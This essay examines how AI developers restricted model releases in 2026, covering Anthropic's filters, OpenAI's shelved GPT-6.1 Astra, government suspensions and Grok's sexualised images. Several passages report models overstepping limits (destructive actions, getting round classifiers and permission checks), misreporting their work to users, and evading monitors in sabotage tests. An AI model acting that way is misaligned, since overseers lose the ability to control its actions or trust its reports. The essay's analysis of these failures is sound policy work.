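In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for either version. Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A critical jailbreak is severe on all four measures, so one that worked but took an expert a week to develop might not be rated critical.

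Even when the filter works, the public can still get hacking help from Opus 4.8. How much the filter reduces this help depends on the task. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit for known Firefox flaws in 88.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. On the browser benchmark, which gives credit for partial progress, they scored 78% and 40%.

Opus 4.8 has its own, weaker safeguards, and Anthropic's automated attacker got it to complete 57% of the short tasks. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 provides no extra cyber help compared with Opus 4.8, which was already public. That is a sound argument about the added risk, as long as the filter works. But if Opus 4.8 was already too risky, sending requests back to it doesn't fix the problem.

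### Biologists and defenders bore most of the cost

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The share must have been far higher for biologists, because the model at first did not answer most requests about biology and chemistry. An average over all sessions hides this difference, just as an average safety score can hide a failure in one domain.

Anthropic says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own drug design work about tenfold. It also says that in blind comparisons, its scientists preferred the model's ideas in molecular biology to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. These are a company's claims about its own product, but if they are even roughly right, the restriction denied outside biologists substantial help with their research.

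The usual test for wrongly refused requests would not have revealed this problem. Anthropic found that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive topics through a direct connection and 0.49% in the company's app. Those requests were spread across 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, so the rates are a poor guide to how the filter affects people who work mainly on viruses.

Anthropic had made the filters broad so that it could release the model sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 7 August, describes a change that cut biology-related fallbacks to the older model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Most of the benefit went to everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what might cause a symptom. If the 85% figure is right, the first version mostly diverted questions that Anthropic later considered safe for Fable 5 to answer.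 The change came two months after launch, and Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time because of a US government order.

Anthropic took longer to loosen the cyber filter. When it brought Fable 5 back, it published a list of the cyber harms that the classifiers were and were not meant to prevent. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic sorts cyber activity into four groups to decide whether to allow, monitor or block a request.

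In September, Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run. It reasoned that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The distinction is imperfect because anyone can read the source code of open-source software, which much of the internet depends on. Fable 5.1 also blocked fewer purely defensive tasks than Fable 5, but more than the less capable Opus 5.

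Anthropic also shares some of the benefit through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest repairs for people to review. Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without direct access to the model. This seems a good compromise for defenders who mainly need their own software fixed, though it doesn't help an independent researcher who wants to study a new kind of attack.

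Vetted access also gives someone the power to choose who gets help first. TechCentral reported that in June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. OpenAI worried that such a process would keep advanced tools from cybersecurity professionals, developers and partners abroad. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive testing but objected to the government "picking the customers". A list of approved users would probably include a large software company but not a small hospital, although attackers may target both.

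### How OpenAI released a model rated Critical

Cybersecurity alone determined the release restrictions on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI limited both who could use the model first and what they could do with it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme would get Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers following within days. OpenAI gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to defenders through Daybreak Blue, a part of the programme.

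The public version could help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but it blocked requests to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Astra refused a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk. OpenAI therefore used different safeguards for different people, as its framework allows. It relied on refusals, classifiers and monitoring for the public, and partly on trust for the testers.

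The framework also called for a halt to the development of any Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In practice the halt was partial, and OpenAI worked out the requirements while it was under way:

- After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.
- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out a Critical level in Astra. The company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.
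- On 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of other tasks were still paused, according to OpenAI. It was moving safety work to the more secure systems first.
- On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.
- On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release, which began two days later.

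OpenAI can argue that it did more than the policy required. The required halt applies to models that have reached Critical, and OpenAI slowed Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed that rating. By then, it had also specified that the safeguards must stop malicious users from developing new exploits or carrying out whole attacks against well-defended systems, and must detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI had encrypted stored copies of Astra and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

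On a stricter reading, the halt should have begun on 7 August, because OpenAI's practice is to treat a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. Yet some work on Astra continued while the company was still defining the requirements. OpenAI also described those requirements in blog posts and a system card before it had revised the framework, so outsiders had no fixed standard to compare them with. The release still fits the wording of the policy, because OpenAI may end a halt by writing the Critical standard itself. OpenAI also judged whether it had met that standard.

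A refusal rate of 91.5% would not justify the release by itself, so OpenAI's case depends heavily on the other safeguards. OpenAI warned that these would cause more friction than it wanted, including for defenders. They can pause or stop legitimate work that has no obvious link to cybersecurity, especially long-running tasks. On ordinary sensitive topics, OpenAI found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, but it tested the model without the outside filters.

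### Google restricted the whole model first

On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would for now release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview in April.

Restricting a whole model to a small group of users is simpler than restricting one domain, because the developer doesn't need a filter that can tell dangerous requests from safe ones. It also protects against weak domains that nobody has found yet, at least while the group stays small. The drawback is that people with harmless requests, such as translation, also have to wait for access. Anthropic took about two months to follow Mythos Preview with a public model that had filters, so restricting the whole model can be a reasonable first step while a developer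 builds a narrower limit.

### Published weights can't be recalled

All three companies kept their models' weights private. A developer that publishes its weights loses its classifiers, account monitoring and identity checks. Refusal training remains in the model, but a skilled user can train it away. Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most durable method because it leaves no safeguard to switch off, although a user can still try to teach the model the missing material.

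Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't correct mistakes in the copies people already have. Anthropic started with broad filters, loosened them as it learned which requests were harmless, and planned to repair any serious jailbreak quickly. If it had published the weights, it could still have announced a better safeguard, but nobody with the old copy would have had to use it. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights private through months of attempts to break the model, but it still can't undo publication afterward.

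Theft can also bypass a restriction. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's biology abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe such attackers are prioritising this. Distillation is slower, but Anthropic says it has already found large-scale attempts to distil its models. A copy made this way could have many of the original's abilities without its filters.

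### A tendency to exceed instructions has no subject to block

A filter can block requests for help with hacking because they have something in common. But a model that deletes other people's files to finish its task might do so while preparing a budget or organising photographs, and no list of forbidden subjects would cover both.

Restricting what a model can do in some domains may not make it behave better. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Fable 5 is much less able to hack or design viruses for the public, but Anthropic expects it to behave about as well as Mythos 5 because both use the same underlying model.

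Anthropic also considered two new risks from releasing the model to everyone: that the model might undermine research at other AI companies, or decisions inside major governments. It judged the overall risk from such behaviour to be very low, but acknowledged that it can't monitor its customers' use nearly as well as its own. By September it had raised that rating to low, because recent incidents in cyber tests had made it less certain.

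OpenAI responded to this kind of risk by monitoring much more than hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), whenever Astra is used with tools outside the company, OpenAI checks for signs of unauthorised behaviour, which requires significant computing power. But when OpenAI asked Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks without being caught, the model sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. AISI's simulated attacks, described earlier, also suggest that good behaviour in most settings doesn't guarantee good behaviour in all settings.

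The tendency can weaken the other restrictions too. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. It did so to complete the user's task and not, as far as Anthropic could tell, for any aim of its own. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. Even so, a service with 10 million responses a day could see hundreds of them daily at a rate just under that limit. (The volume is invented.)

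A developer can still restrict what the model can reach by cutting off internet access, withholding passwords, or requiring a person to approve risky steps. These limits don't depend on the subject of the task, so they suit this domain better than a topic filter does. But they make the model less useful for almost everyone who wants it to work alone. By the end of September, Astra was also powering *dots*, OpenAI's always-on agents, which would lose much of their purpose if someone had to approve every step. If such limits are too unreliable or make the model much less useful, the remaining option is to hold back the whole model, as OpenAI did when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

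## What has it cost to hold systems back, and to release them with a weak domain?

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers kept their existing models and went without an upgrade for a few weeks. The other delays of 2026 also seem to have been fairly short, but most had little to do with a failure in one safety domain. The US government ordered or requested two of them, and Anthropic chose a third as a general precaution. The largest recorded harm in these cases came from a released system. Around the turn of the year, xAI's chatbot Grok produced millions of sexualised images, including images of real women and children, before xAI restricted the function responsible.

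### GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less and overstepped more

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* describes it as better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at handling complex jobs alone, and less likely to give up when a task gets hard.

The model's weak domain was unauthorised action. In OpenAI's internal tests, it sometimes carried on without checking with the user and used outside tools when that could be risky. It also sometimes misled users about what it had done.

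OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. She described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task "hits friction" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

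The trade-off probably arises because a model that learns to persist when a program crashes may also persist when a folder is locked. The user would like the model to find a way round the crash, but somebody may have locked the folder on purpose, so the model should stop and ask.

Suppose 100 tasks run into obstacles, of which 90 are faults and 10 are deliberate limits. A model that always stops finishes none of the tasks and breaks no limits. A model that always pushes on might finish all 100, but it breaks ten limits. A score for completed work strongly favours the second model, while a separate test of authorisation fails it. (The numbers are invented.)

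OpenAI made the decision itself. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework did not require it, because none of the three domains that can stop a release covers a tendency to exceed instructions. After its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and the decision fits that promise.

Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* called the decision a delay, while Digital Trends called it a cancellation. Both are partly right, because OpenAI dropped this version but hoped to build later models on the same base. The next Astra it released publicly was GPT-6.2, whose system card is dated 17 November. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better Astra than they would have with an October launch.

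### Customers got a cheaper model the next day

OpenAI reduced the loss to customers from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra by releasing a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, one day later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, the smaller model nearly matches the earlier GPT-6 Astra at coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price. Customers with the hardest tasks had more reason to want GPT-6.1 Astra. On one test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra still led with 68.1%, although it cost $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

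OpenAI also reported that the new Sol was better at respecting limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives the results of two tests designed to provoke bad behaviour:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Tried to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

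The last column describes the Astra already on sale, not GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had just shelved. Jain's statement included no failure rates for the shelved model, so we can't tell from it whether that model did worse than the Sol that OpenAI released a day later. Even if their rates were similar, OpenAI could have had good reason to release Sol and hold back Astra, because a more capable and persistent model can do more damage each time it oversteps.

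### The next Astra had weak domains too

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with restrictions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and self-improvement. In a test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran code of an attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The testing firm Irregular found that the model could also discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. One of these flaws let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system.

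OpenAI responded by tightening its default limits on higher-risk cyber requests. It acknowledged that this hinders some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber work. Tiered release worked roughly as intended here. Security researchers, who work in the weak domain, got a worse tool for their field, while most other customers got a better model at a 20% lower price.

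It is harder to say whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. One complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra was that it misdescribed its own work. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on a task, although the two did about equally well on most other tests of behaviour. Without a published pass mark, it is unclear whether OpenAI considered these omissions less serious than the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra or accepted a lower standard.

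In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make his reading plausible, but nobody has measured how much worse the model behaves when it believes it is unobserved.

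### Washington's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, TechCentral reported. The company probably had no quick way to tell who was a foreign national, since a billing address doesn't establish citizenship.

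The government cited national security, which is much broader than a safety domain. Hacking was probably part of the concern, because when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the cyber harms its filters were meant to prevent. But the order divided users by nationality, whereas a restriction aimed at hacking would have blocked the hacking functions and let an accountant in Toronto keep using the model for spreadsheets.

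Access returned in steps:

- On 26 June, Anthropic announced that the government had let it release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations.
- On 27 June, Axios reported that officials were close to letting Anthropic restore Fable 5, perhaps within the week.
- By 7 August, Fable 5 was back, and Anthropic was loosening its biology filters.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government was relying on who its users were. Some US organisations were without Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and the public was without Fable 5 for at least 15 days.

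When Fable 5 was suspended, the public lost very little help with hacking, biology and chemistry, because its filters already sent most such questions to an older model. People mainly lost help with tasks the filters allowed, such as writing, ordinary programming and analysis. The suspension reduced danger only to the extent that someone could get past the filters, and outside experts had not found a reliable way to do that by the time of release. Mythos 5's vetted partners, who had been using it to find flaws in important software, lost more than the public did.

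The suspension may still have prevented harm. Nobody had tested the filters against the whole public for more than three days, and a foreign intelligence service might have found a way through them. Anthropic was also in a legal and regulatory dispute with the government at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the suspension reflected security concerns rather than that dispute.

### GPT-5.6 waited at the government's request

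OpenAI accepted a milder limit on 26 June. It postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and first gave access to a small group of partners whose details it shared with the authorities. OpenAI attributed the delay to this request, not to a bad result in any one domain.

An executive order that month had created a voluntary scheme that let developers offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. It expected "broader availability in the coming weeks" and said such government oversight should not become a permanent standard.

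The new line-up included Sol, which was the most capable model, the mid-tier Terra, and the cheaper Luna. The limit seems to have covered all three, which would mean it also held back models whose main attraction was their price. Customers could still use OpenAI's earlier models, so they lost only the improvement, for some weeks. Businesses and security teams outside the chosen group also fell behind competitors inside it, which would not have happened if the release had been delayed for everyone.

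Officials may have used the time to find weaknesses for OpenAI to repair. But unless they or OpenAI publish the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the review prevented a serious attack or found nothing.

### Anthropic delayed training, not just release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks. News reports differed on whether the delay applied to the release of Anthropic's latest model (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026) or to training (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

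*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The same essay describes two other delays that are easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and it had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly distinguishes the training and release decisions.

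No single weak domain caused the training delay. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including senior technical staff. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

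The paused releases look more like a response to a weak domain. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers fell below the standard it wanted for more capable models, and it waited to release those models until it could improve the classifiers. It did not say how long the pause lasted.

### What six weeks cost Anthropic

Customers lost nothing immediately, since Anthropic had not begun to train the model. They will probably get its successor later than they would have. Anthropic kept selling new products in the meantime, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November.

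Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" for the company, because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace applied to the delayed work, Anthropic would lose as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in a twelve-week delay in 2025.

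Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after their stock market debut. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining several global indexes. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it suggests they didn't consider the delay a disaster.

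Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, Anthropic would have given up little by delaying.

Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told prospective investors, in a filing dated 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. The company has also let outside evaluators, including METR, work inside it with access similar to an employee's. They could perhaps confirm when training started and what the computers were doing until then, which would answer most of this objection.

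Anthropic may have lost more from its earlier restriction of Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic is estimating its own sacrifice here, so it may be overstating it.

### Does a delay hand the lead to China?

Opponents of delay often say that it lets Chinese developers catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the effect depends on what developers delay. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods.

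If US companies keep building models but release each one six months later, Chinese developers also get new models to learn from about six months later. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap between US and Chinese models would probably hold, and might widen. But a limit on the computing power or methods used to build models slows the American developers themselves. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

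The argument about release works best if every US company waits. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Chinese developers could still learn from Anthropic's latest public models. The argument also doesn't cover Anthropic's training delay, which slows Anthropic as well as anyone learning from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei accepts some delay because he thinks developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. But he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

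### Grok produced sexualised images by the million

In late December 2025, the social network X gave its users a button for editing pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI. Users asked Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly beneath the woman's own post. Some of the people in the pictures were children.

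xAI had reason to expect this. In August 2025, a reporter at The Verge found that Grok's new video tool produced topless footage of Taylor Swift, although the reporter had not asked for nudity. Later that year, xAI made image editing easier and put it in front of X's users.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced there in that period. The New York Times, which counted only images of women over nine days, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images.

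Both estimates indicate that the problem was enormous, but the details are less certain. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth. The Center's total also includes pictures that Grok may have generated from a written description, so it doesn't show how many real people had their photographs altered without consent.

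xAI narrowed the function in two steps. On 9 January, it limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, which still let anyone with a subscription create such pictures. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. At the average rate the Center had found, each day of waiting meant about 270,000 more sexualised images. The later restriction also leaked. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, most of their prompts still produced sexualised images.

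Governments differed over how much to restrict. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked all of Grok on 10 and 11 January. This stopped people there from making the images through ordinary access, but it also stopped them from using Grok to answer questions or write code. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. California's attorney general also began an investigation. These three left the rest of Grok running while they investigated.

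Blocking the one function before release would have taken very little away from honest users, because hardly anyone has a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph. Some people who misused Grok might have used existing "nudify" apps instead, but Grok probably added a great deal of harm that those apps would not have caused, because it was free at first, needed only a short public request, and showed the picture to the victim's own followers.

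OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no threshold for sexual images of real people, and the EU Code does not include them among its four compulsory risks. A company could therefore apply a strict weakest-domain rule under either document and still release a product like this one.

### Only some of these were weakest-domain blocks

| Case | Weak domain | Who decided | What they held back or restricted | Kind of decision |
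|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised action, with misleading reports to users | OpenAI | The whole model | Weakest-domain block |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security, probably including hacking | US government; Anthropic extended the suspension to everyone | Both models | Political, based on users' nationality |
| GPT-5.6 | No failed domain given as the reason | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Public access | Government precaution |
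| Anthropic's next model | No single domain | Anthropic | The start of pretraining | General pause |
| Anthropic's paused releases | Misuse | Anthropic | General release of some new models | Probably a weakest-domain block |
| Grok's image editing | Sexual images of real people | xAI | One function, after release | Late restriction of the weak domain |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a model held back because of its weakest domain, since OpenAI acknowledged that the model had improved in other ways. Anthropic's paused releases are probably examples too, though the company did not say which kinds of misuse the classifiers were missing.

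The two government cases are poor evidence about the downsides of a weakest-domain rule. Such a rule would have allowed the release of GPT-5.6 if every domain had passed, and it would have let Anthropic repair or close a failing domain without checking anyone's nationality. Blaming all the delays of 2026 on strict safety tests would therefore overstate the downsides of those tests. It would also be a mistake to count every pause as proof that companies follow such a rule.

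GPT-6 Astra's restricted release in September belongs between these cases. One failing domain determined its limits, but most customers still got the model.

### A harm avoided leaves no record

The Center could count Grok's images because people had made them and posted them publicly. OpenAI never let the public run GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can count the files it would have deleted or the passwords it would have used without permission.

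Rare disasters are even harder to judge. Suppose each of 12 models released in a year has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 11%. If a regulator blocked all 12, it couldn't show that the blocks had helped, because there would probably have been no catastrophe anyway. Correct blocks can therefore look like mistakes for a long time. A company can also exploit this by claiming that any delay prevented a disaster, since nobody can prove otherwise.

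The harm from holding a system back is only partly recorded. A company knows roughly how much revenue it lost, and customers complain when a product is late, but nobody records the experiment a biologist didn't try because the better model wasn't available, or the software flaw a defender failed to find. Harm from released models can also stay hidden, since a criminal who uses AI to write malware has no reason to mention it.

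A developer can estimate how many common failures it avoids by holding a model back. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had about 630 serious failures per million tasks. If GPT-6.1 Astra had twice that rate, releasing it in place of GPT-6 Astra would have added about 630 serious failures per million similar tasks. The doubling is hypothetical, but OpenAI could measure the actual rate by running the shelved model on the same tasks, and publish the result. Outsiders could then compare an estimate of the everyday harm avoided with the few weeks customers waited, though they still wouldn't know the chance of a catastrophe.
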